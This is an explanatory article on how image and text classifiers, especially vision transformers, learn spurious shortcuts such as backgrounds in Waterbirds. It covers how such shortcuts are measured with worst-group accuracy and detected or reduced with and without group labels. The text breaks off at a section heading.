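# Finding and removing shortcuts in transformer models without human annotation

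## Shortcuts, groups and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from training examples that people have labelled with the right class. Shortcut learning happens when the model relies on a property that merely accompanies the right class in those examples. Such a model scores well on data that resemble its training set but fails when the property no longer accompanies the class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens, which differed from hospital to hospital. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of hundreds of models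 for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images. Shortcuts based on age had often inflated the reported accuracies, and none of the models transferred to real diagnostic settings.

Many remedies require someone to label whether each example has the misleading property. This is expensive, and someone must already know what to look for. Newer methods are designed to find and weaken shortcuts without these labels.

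### A correlation is not yet a shortcut

A core feature is a property of the input that is relevant to the task, such as a bird's shape when the task is to name the bird. A spurious feature correlates with a class in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on, often because it is easier to learn than the core feature.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A task maps input features to a target, and a subset of those features is relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that subset is spurious, however strong it is. A shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Counting is enough to establish a correlation, given the right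 annotations, but establishing a shortcut requires changing or removing the feature and checking whether the model's answers change.

According to the survey, spurious correlations have two origins. Some exist in the world, where waterbirds really do spend more time on water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on what someone wants the model to do, and the data set doesn't contain that information. If the task were to recognise habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one.

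### The Waterbirds example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, now a standard test data set, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection, labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all others "landbird", and pasted each bird onto a forest, an ocean or a lake. In the training set, 95% of each class had the matching background of land or water.

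This yields four groups, a group being all examples with the same class and the same value of the spurious feature. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on recovering groups from heat maps of a model's decisions, lists their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
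| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Kirichenko and colleagues, among others, report the training counts with the class names swapped. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land.

The two middle rows hold the bias-conflicting examples, whose spurious feature points to the wrong class. The training set has only 240 of them. A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95%), but it gets every image in the two bias-conflicting groups wrong.

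Average accuracy hides this, so researchers report worst-group accuracy (WGA) beside it. Write $n_g$ for the number of examples in group $g$, $n$ for the total, $y_i$ for the right class of example $i$ and $\hat y_i$ for the model's answer. Then

$$\text{Acc}_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]$$

$$\text{Average accuracy}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g \qquad\qquad \text{WGA}=\min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

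where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The background-only classifier has an average accuracy of 95% and a WGA of 0%.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds can mean two things, depending on whether the weights $n_g/n$ come from the test set or the training set. The test set splits each class evenly between the backgrounds, so a classifier that uses only the background would get a raw average of 50%. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training proportions when they report average test accuracy, which would raise this classifier's average to 95%.

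Real networks rely partly on the background and partly on the bird. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples, where the loss measures how wrong an answer is. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a convolutional network of the kind that dominated image recognition before transformers. It fitted the training images perfectly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images, but 60.0% on the worst group.

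Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network uses the backgrounds that correlate with the labels. On their own version of the data, again with a 95% match, a ResNet-50 had a WGA of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, without changing the network, its WGA rose to 93.7%. The network could therefore recognise the birds well enough, but the original backgrounds were changing its answers.

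Groups work the same way in text. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" often accompany contradictions. Splitting each of the three classes by whether the second sentence contains a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence follows from the first but contains a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Sagawa and colleagues trained a text transformer in the ordinary way, and it scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

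### How a transformer reaches a class

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that nearly the same design can classify images when given small squares of the image instead of words. ViT-B/16 is a common mid-sized version of this image model.

1. It cuts the image into patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels and patches of $P \times P$ pixels give $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224-by-224 image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. A learned linear map turns each patch into a token, here a vector of 768 numbers. A text model instead splits its input into words or word fragments and looks up a vector for each.
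2. It adds to each token a position embedding, a learned vector that encodes where the patch lay. It also puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence.
3. The tokens pass through 12 layers. In each, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes every token separately.
4. The class token's final vector serves as a summary of the image. A linear layer, the head, turns it into one score per class, and the highest score is the answer.

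The encoder is everything before the head. Some methods leave the encoder fixed and fit only a new head, which is called last-layer retraining.

Attention computes three vectors from each token $z_i$ by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one token, compared with the keys of all the others, determines how much it takes from each:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}, \qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

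Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Each layer of ViT-B/16 does this 12 times in parallel, with different matrices. Each copy is called an attention "head", which is unrelated to the classifying head. Kuhn and colleagues also use the keys in the last attention block to compare patches, since keys encode what information a patch makes available to the others.

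The formula also shows why a vision transformer still runs after some tokens are removed. No learned matrix in the layers has a size that depends on $N$. The sums over $j$ and $m$ have fewer terms, the weights still add up to 1, and the class token still has 768 numbers. Kuhn and colleagues delete patches after adding the position embeddings, so each remaining patch keeps its original location.

Patches can't simply be deleted from a convolutional network's input, because the network works on a full grid of pixels. To hide part of an image, a researcher has to replace it with grey, black or blur, and the model may react to the replacement pixels. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) removes tokens to avoid this problem. But if the deleted patches contain the bird, the core feature is lost too, so it is important to choose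 the right patches.

### What group labels make possible

A group label is an annotation that gives an example's group in addition to its class. With such labels for the training set, the remedy can be quite direct. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

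where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for every group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training update by the weight of the example's group.

A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones. When it does, even the worst group's training loss is close to zero, which leaves Group DRO little to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needs something to limit fitting, such as a strong penalty on large parameters. With that penalty, its WGA on Waterbirds was 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training under the same penalty. After a wider search over settings, the figures were 91.4% and 63.7%, though Group DRO had lower average accuracy, 93.5% compared with 97.0%.

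Group subsampling (SUBG) is cruder. It cuts every group down to the size of the smallest and then trains in the ordinary way. In the notation of *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), it draws at random from each group $D_g$ a subset $D_g^{ss}$ with

$$|D_g^{ss}|=\min_{g'}|D_{g'}|$$

On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images and discards more than 95% of the training set. In those 224 images the background matches the bird type exactly half the time, so it no longer helps predict the label. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured a WGA of 89.1% for SUBG and 87.1% for Group DRO, a difference within the error bars. On MultiNLI, where negation words appear in only a small share of the examples, Group DRO did clearly better, with 78.0% against 68.9% for SUBG.

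### Where human knowledge enters

Both methods use group labels explicitly. Other methods train without group labels but still depend on them in a less obvious way, to choose settings such as the learning rate or when to stop training. Researchers usually try many settings and keep the run that does best on a validation set. If that set has group labels, they can keep the run with the best WGA.

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much group labels help in choosing settings, averaging over four benchmarks. When they used the labels to choose settings, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.5% and Group DRO reached 80.5%. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, ordinary training lost 15.6 points and Group DRO lost 14.9. Group DRO with labels for training but not for choosing settings therefore ended near 66%, below ordinary training with labels only for choosing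 settings. At least on these benchmarks, the labels helped more in choosing settings than in training.

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) object on these grounds to methods that count as unsupervised because they train without group labels. They add that these methods tend to assume every group appears at least occasionally in the training data. When some groups were missing entirely, most of the methods they tested did no better than ordinary training.

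Human knowledge can enter in at least six places:

| Place | What people supply | In Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | The right answer for each training example | "Waterbird" for a pelican |
| Group labels in training | The value of the spurious feature as well | "Waterbird, on land" |
| Group labels for choosing settings | The same, for the validation set | Keeping the run that does best on its worst group |
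| Naming the suspect feature | A judgement, from a person or a language model, that a feature is irrelevant | "Forest is scenery" |
| Make-up of the validation set | The share of bias-conflicting examples | Half, against 5% in training |
| Pretrained models | Earlier choices of images, labels and training goals | Starting from a network trained on ImageNet |

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced their validation set by background, and they warn that in a typical application it would be a random sample of the skewed training data. A random sample of 1,199 images would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of the actual 133, and a single mistake would then change that group's accuracy by 7 points. The balance also helps methods that never see group labels. A classifier that uses only the background scores 50% on this validation set, so average accuracy is enough to expose it.

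Lao (2026) argues in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* that people supervise a model through the data they select and the training goals they set, even when they attach no labels. For example, photographers put their subject in the middle of the frame, and the builders of data sets keep such pictures. Similarly, a training goal that treats an image and its mirror image as the same thing is reasonable for most objects but wrong for road signs. Lao inspected the 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2020 to 2025, and found that a growing share relied on a model that others had pretrained. The counts show that this dependence is common, but they don't measure how much of any one method's success comes from it.

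Lao asks authors to disclose, among other things, which pretrained model they use, what data it was trained on, and whether anyone tuned settings on the evaluation data. This request applies directly to shortcut removal. For example, Kuhn and colleagues search for shortcuts without group labels, but their ViT-B/16 is pretrained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in a thousand human-defined classes.

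The distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is more than a matter of words, even though all machine learning involves human choices. Lao accepts that some assumptions are unavoidable and argues that this is a reason to state them. For shortcuts, the distinction also matters in practice, because the six kinds of knowledge differ greatly in how hard they are to get. A hospital with no group labels can download a pretrained network in minutes, but it will find it harder to assemble a validation set rich in bias-conflicting cases when nobody there knows yet what the bias is.

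## Waterbirds, CelebA and ImageNet: how vision transformers come to rely on spurious features

A network can classify most Waterbirds training images correctly by using either the bird or the background. Ordinary training often leads it to use the background because the bird and the background agree in most of the images that make up the average loss, and the background is usually easier to extract.

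### How ordinary training produces a shortcut

Let $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let $f(x)$ be the model's score for image $x$. The logistic loss, the probability $p$ that the model gives to the right class, and the slope of the loss are

$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{-y f(x)}\right),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y f(x)}},\qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\,(y f(x))}=1-p$$

The last quantity, $1-p$, is the example's pull, meaning how strongly it moves the score towards the right answer. At the start the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every image has a pull of 0.5. Suppose the model then learns to give 99% probability to the class that the background suggests. The pulls in the Waterbirds training set become:

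| Training images | Number | Pull of each at the start | Total | Pull of each once the background fits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the class | 4,555 | 0.5 | 2,277.5 | 0.01 | 45.6 |
| Background conflicts with the class | 240 | 0.5 | 120 | 0.99 | 237.6 |

The 99% is a round figure. A model that could use only the background would settle near 95%, where the two totals are equal.

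In a toy model with one weight for the bird and one for the background, every image pulls the bird's weight in the right direction, and these pulls add up to 2,397.5 at the start. The 240 conflicting images pull the background's weight in the opposite direction from the rest, so its net pull is 2,157.5. The bird therefore has a slight advantage, and the majority's dominance alone doesn't produce a shortcut.

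A model can come to rely on a less predictive feature because that feature is easier to extract. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Hermann and colleagues' distinction between a feature's predictivity, which is how well it indicates the class, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the toy model, availability is the size of the signal. If the background's signal is three times as large as the bird's, its weight receives three times the gradient, and each unit of weight moves the score three times as far. The background's contribution then grows about eight times as fast as the bird's, even though the background is less predictive. Simplicity bias is Shah and colleagues' term for the general tendency to learn simple features first, and sometimes only those.

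Once the model has fitted the labels using the background, the total gradient on the weight for the bird feature drops from 2,397.5 to about 283. The 4,555 majority images now contribute only 46 of that, even though their birds still predict the label. Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect as gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early reduces the gradient available for learning another.

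The 240 conflicting images still strongly influence training, and in the toy model they would eventually correct the error. A large network can instead memorise them one by one, after which they stop influencing training and the shortcut remains. This matches Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, which classified every training image correctly but still did badly on the worst group.

Real training runs show the same order of events. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a model trained on coloured digits learned colour rapidly at first, and shape became dominant only later. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned a small pretrained vision transformer, ViT-S/16, on Waterbirds. The average training loss was near zero after 20 epochs (passes through the data), while the loss on bias-conflicting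 images took 40 epochs to level off. This timing is consistent with gradient starvation but doesn't prove it, because rare images might also take longer for other reasons.

Removing the conflicting images is a more direct test. Ghosal and colleagues removed growing shares of the waterbirds on land from the training set, leaving only five in the extreme case. WGA fell for both ViT-S/16 and a convolutional network, and the convolutional network's WGA was close to chance with 90% of those images removed. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) includes a version of Waterbirds with no conflicting images. After ordinary fine-tuning, a convolutional CLIP model, pretrained on images with captions, had a WGA of 73.9% when the background matched the bird type in the usual 95% of training images, and 18.7% when it matched in all of them.

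Recent theory suggests one more reason why a transformer might learn a background first. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer learning a task in which only some input positions matter for each answer. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. When the researchers supplied the right attention pattern, the model learned the task immediately, so the slow part was learning which positions to attend to. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) also finds that attention can learn later than the output layer in a shallow transformer that recognises a formal language.

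The two papers' results suggest how a vision transformer might come to rely on the background, though neither paper studies spurious features or images. If attention starts out roughly even, the average over 196 patches already contains the colour and texture of a forest, whereas picking out a beak requires selective attention. The model would then be able to use the background earlier in training. This should matter less for a pretrained transformer, whose attention may already pick out objects.

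### Conflicting results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Vision transformers have a reputation for resisting shortcuts, largely because of work by Ghosal and colleagues. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in the ordinary way and measured a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds. The best convolutional network in their comparison had more than twice as many parameters but reached only 80.5%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, ViT-B/16 reached 94.1%.

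They also pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both a land and a water background. When ViT-B/16 classified one image of a pair correctly, it gave the same answer for the other in 93.9% of cases. This is good evidence that the model relies little on the background, because the two images show the same bird on different backgrounds.

Their evidence that attention is responsible is weaker. In the example images, the patches that received the most attention covered beaks, claws and feathers, but this doesn't show that the answer depended on those patches. They also limited how far away a patch could attend, and WGA fell steadily as they tightened the limit. They imposed the limit only at test time, so some of the drop may have occurred because the model hadn't trained with it.

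Li and colleagues report much lower figures for ordinary training of ViT-B/16, as the baseline for CHORD, their method for retraining the last layer without group labels. The main results are:

| Source | Model | Pretraining data | CelebA target | WGA, Waterbirds | WGA, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | Grey hair | 89.3% | 94.1% |
| Ghosal and colleagues | DeiT-B/16 (same architecture) | ImageNet-1k | Grey hair | 44.6% | 88.0% |
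| Kuhn and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | Not stated | No result of their own | Above 90% |
| Li and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Not stated in the main text | Blond hair | 78.97% | 39.72% |

The high figures may have fewer independent confirmations than it seems. Kuhn and colleagues state that WGA on Waterbirds was over 90%, but the appendix they refer to gives only Ghosal and colleagues' 89.3%. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) also lists 89.30% and 94.10% for ordinary training, because its models came from earlier work.

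#### CelebA: different prediction targets

The two CelebA figures come from different tasks. Ghosal and colleagues predicted grey hair, with gender as the spurious feature. Of the 4,010 grey-haired people in their training set, 3,208 were men, so women made up 20% of the class. Li and colleagues predicted blond hair. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the standard training set for that task, so men make up less than 6% of the class. Of all the men in the set, 98% are not blond, so a model that treats "man" as evidence against "blond" will seldom be wrong in training.

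A model's worst-group accuracy (WGA) can depend heavily on which attribute it predicts, even on the same photographs. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with blond hair as the target and gender as the spurious feature, then swapped the two. Its WGA was 47.20% when it predicted hair colour and 87.22% when it predicted gender.

This also makes Kuhn and colleagues' result hard to interpret. They describe it as a replication of the earlier CelebA result, but they don't name the predicted attribute in their appendix. They list blond hair, beards and shirt collars there as possible shortcuts for identifying women or men, which would make sense if the model was predicting gender.

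The 94.1% is for grey hair, so it is compatible with the 39.72% for blond hair and doesn't show that a vision transformer resists the blond-hair shortcut. The change of target probably accounts for much of the 54-point gap. Pretraining seems to be a smaller factor, since Ghosal and colleagues' CelebA result fell only 6 points when they switched from ImageNet-21k to ImageNet-1k. But none of these papers trained the same transformer on both targets, so exactly how much each factor contributed is unknown.

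#### Waterbirds: pretraining and fine-tuning

On Waterbirds the classes and groups are the same, so they can't explain the 10-point gap. If the worst group was waterbirds on land in both cases, the gap is about 66 of 642 test images. Ghosal and colleagues' three runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pretraining data is the strongest candidate explanation. ImageNet-21k has 12.8 million images by Ghosal and colleagues' count, about ten times as many as ImageNet-1k. When the same transformer architecture was pretrained on the smaller set, its worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 44.6%. The convolutional networks lost only 12 to 20 points and ended up ahead of the transformers. Ghosal and colleagues therefore claim that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks after large-scale pretraining and less robust without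 it. The two transformers also differed in the image augmentations used during pretraining, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data.

Fine-tuning is another candidate. Ghosal and colleagues enlarged the images to 384 by 384 pixels, which gives 576 patches instead of 196, and trained ViT-B/16 for 2,000 steps of 512 images, or more than 200 passes through the training set. The length matters because, in their runs with ViT-S/16, average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs while accuracy on bias-conflicting images kept improving until about epoch 50, so stopping when the average levelled off would have produced a less robust model. Li and colleagues used the ordinary training recipe that Kirichenko and colleagues had developed for other networks.

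Li and colleagues' transformer had an average accuracy of 92.89%, compared with 96.75% for Ghosal and colleagues' model. The gap could mean that Li and colleagues' model was weaker, perhaps because it was undertrained, but the two averages may also weight the groups differently.

LaBonte and colleagues show how much such details can change WGA. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 and ResNet, which are convolutional, and Swin, a vision transformer with a different design from ViT-B/16, and trained to completion without early stopping. They compared three ways of balancing the classes, none of which needs group labels:

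- Subsetting discards examples from the larger classes until all classes are the same size.
- Upsampling draws examples from the smaller classes more often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller classes.

On CelebA, upsampling and upweighting helped early in training, but WGA then collapsed to about the level of unbalanced training. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the blond men, whose images are repeated far more often or given far more weight. This matches the memorisation step described above. Once the network has memorised the blond men, training on them no longer reduces its reliance on the shortcut.

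Subsetting did best on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 74.1% for ConvNeXt-V2, because it keeps every blond man and discards people who aren't blond. It hurt performance on Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, so balancing the classes cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues got a better result on Waterbirds, 81.1%, by discarding images until the imbalance was 2 to 1 and then upsampling the rest. Larger models generally had better WGA, but only with a suitable form of class balancing.

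The best of these options depends on which group is small, but LaBonte and colleagues found a way to choose between them without group labels. They used accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels. On all three data sets where they compared balancing methods, this gave the same choice as WGA. The result is encouraging, although three data sets are a small sample.

Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report using class balancing for their ordinary baselines, so it can't be confirmed as a cause of the Waterbirds gap. Pretraining data, image size, training length and other settings remain possible causes, and no experiment has varied them one at a time between the two setups. A useful test would fine-tune both sets of pretrained weights with the same recipe to predict both grey and blond hair.

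### Removing one token at a time on ImageNet

Worst-group accuracy requires someone to define the groups. Kang and colleagues instead look for reliance on irrelevant regions in individual images, in a study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026. For each image, they record the probability $\hat y$ that a ViT-B/16 gives to the right class. They then delete one of the 196 patch tokens, run the model again to get $\hat y_{-k}$, and put the token back before deleting the next. The influence of token $k$ is

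$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}$$

A large positive value means that the model was relying on that patch. The method needs 197 runs of the model per image.

Next, they use the boxes that people drew around the main object in ImageNet's validation images. Let $B_{\text{in}}$ be the tokens inside the box, $B_{\text{out}}$ those outside it, and $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ their numbers. The average and maximum Token Spuriosity Indices are

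$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{k\in B_{\text{out}}}\Delta_k}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{k\in B_{\text{in}}}\Delta_k},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\in B_{\text{out}}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\in B_{\text{in}}}\Delta_k}$$

If the most influential patch outside the box changes the probability by 0.06 and the most influential one inside changes it by 0.03, the M-TSI is 2. A value above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the box.

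Kang and colleagues set aside 11,221 images whose boxes covered more than 160 tokens. They compared three versions of ViT-B/16 on the rest. One had learned from class labels. The other two used self-supervised pretraining, which takes its training signal from the images themselves. In DINO, a student network learns to match a teacher network, and in MAE (masked autoencoder) a network learns to fill in missing parts of an image. The mean scores were:

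| Images | Index | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,317 that all three models got right | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 12,458 that at least one model got wrong | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | A-TSI | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on the area outside the box, while MAE was close to the supervised model on the images that all three got right. Self-supervision alone therefore doesn't explain DINO's result. The models had the same architecture, so the differences must come from training.

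Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely more on spurious features in images they misclassify, but their results only partly support this. M-TSI was higher for those images overall, but A-TSI was lower for the supervised model and for MAE. When the box covered more than 80 tokens, the supervised model's M-TSI was lower as well. The increase in M-TSI comes mainly from images with small objects, and may be partly due to how the index is calculated. With a box of 10 tokens, it compares the highest of 10 values inside the box with the highest of 186 outside, so there are more chances of a large value outside.

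The method found convincing cases, such as watermarks with more influence than the object. But it also gave high scores to classes such as "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", where the object is tiny and its surroundings help identify it. The index can't determine whether the rest of the keyboard is a spurious feature for "space bar". In sports pictures, the models often relied on the person rather than the ball. In other images, the box missed part of the object.

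The boxes rely on human knowledge because someone has to mark the relevant object in each image, though nobody has to name a spurious feature. Replacing the boxes with precise outlines usually changed the scores by less than 0.05, so having the annotation matters more than how detailed it is. Kang and colleagues haven't checked the indices against known spurious features, and they list annotation-free alternatives as future work.

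Deleting one token at a time has a further weakness with backgrounds like those in Waterbirds. If 100 patches show forest, removing one leaves 99 with nearly the same information, and the model's answer may hardly change. Each patch then gets a low influence score even if the model relies heavily on the forest as a whole. The method is better suited to local features such as a watermark.

### Camera traces

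Some shortcuts have no location in the image that a person could mark. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) examines why vision encoders register which camera took a picture and how software processed it. Earlier work had shown that simple classifiers can read this information from an encoder's features. The paper traces the encoders' sensitivity to this information to correlations in the pretraining data. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

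To test the explanation, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet-1k training images with 22 different JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They then varied how often an image received its class's setting, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the correlation grew stronger, the network's features contained more information about the compression. Its accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same link between class and compression, so compression had become a shortcut in the strict sense. The features also contained more information about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not tied to the classes.

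In a similar experiment with real camera data, Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned images with weak, natural and strong links between topic and camera settings. When the links were strong, differences between cameras interfered more with the model's ability to match images by content.

These results complicate the case for large-scale pretraining. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k was associated with less reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds, but the models pretrained on it, including vision transformers, were more sensitive to camera and processing traces. JPEG settings also correlate more strongly with the classes in ImageNet-21k than in ImageNet-1k. Models from the DINO family were less sensitive to these traces, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to their training without class labels or captions. The DINO models were still somewhat sensitive, because camera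 traces also help a model recognise two views of the same image.

Sensitivity fell considerably when Stojnić and colleagues randomly changed colours, blurred images and converted some to grey during training. This requires no labels, but it assumes that colour and fine detail are not needed, which may be wrong when the task is to tell birds apart by their feathers. Token deletion offers little help with this kind of shortcut because compression leaves traces across the whole picture, including inside the object's box, so the remaining patches still carry them.

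## Coloured digits: why class labels alone cannot identify the shortcut

A method that works without group labels still has to decide which of two predictive features is spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no algorithm can do this in general from the inputs and their class labels alone. They describe two ways of generating data that produce the same training set but differ in which feature is spurious, so neither more data of the same kind nor a better network would help.

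### What separate environments add

Lin and colleagues' example uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures of cows to explain why environments matter. Cows might stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, while the animal's own features indicate "cow" equally well in both. The link between pasture and "cow" changes from country to country, which is evidence that the pasture is spurious. Researchers usually shuffle all their examples together, which destroys this evidence.

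Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) makes use of it. IRM looks for a representation of the input for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. The practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2_{w=1}\Big]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $w$ only rescales the scores. The penalty is large if making the model more or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment. A model that relies on pasture can't avoid this penalty, because the right level of confidence differs between the two countries.

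A feature is stable if its relation to the class is the same in every environment. In this setting the stable feature is the core feature, and the unstable one is spurious.

### Two processes with the same joint distribution

Let $X_1$ be the shape of a handwritten digit, $X_2$ its colour and $Y$ its class, each with the value 0 or 1. Half of the examples come from each of two environments. Lin and colleagues define two processes:

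- **Shape is stable.** A fair coin determines $X_1$. The class $Y$ equals $X_1$ with probability 0.75 in both environments. The colour $X_2$ then equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, or 0.85 on average.
- **Colour is stable.** A fair coin determines $X_2$. The class $Y$ equals $X_2$ with probability 0.85 in both environments. The shape $X_1$ then equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, or 0.75 on average.

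After pooling the environments, the probabilities are:

| Features that match the class | If shape is stable | If colour is stable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

Each row splits evenly between $Y=0$ and $Y=1$, so the two processes produce all eight combinations of shape, colour and class at the same rates. An algorithm that receives only the pooled examples must therefore treat both processes alike. Its model will fail to generalise in at least one of them, whether it relies on shape, colour or both. Environment labels make the shortcut easy to identify, because one feature's match with the class stays fixed across environments while the other's changes.

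### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any pooled distribution of inputs and classes from such a process, another process produces the same distribution but has different stable features, at least one of which was spurious in the original.

The proof relies on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in any order. Write $X_v$ for the stable features and $X_s$ for the spurious ones. With a single stable feature,

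$$P(X_v)\,P(Y\mid X_v)\,P(X_s\mid Y,X_v)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)$$

The left side describes a process in which the stable feature comes first and determines the class, apart from some noise. On the right side, the spurious features come first and determine the class, again with some noise. Both sides equal $P(X_v,X_s,Y)$. When there are several stable features, the proof replaces only one of them in this role with the spurious features.

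The theorem assumes that a causal process generated the data, that the stable features are the direct causes of the class, and that the algorithm is given only pooled pairs of inputs and classes. The alternative process need not be plausible. For Waterbirds, it would pick a background, then a class (on water, "waterbird" 85% of the time), and then paste in a bird of that class. People reject this account because they know what "waterbird" means. Like birds and their habitats, Chinese characters in a photograph can be spurious for one task and the core feature for another.

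### The paired experiment

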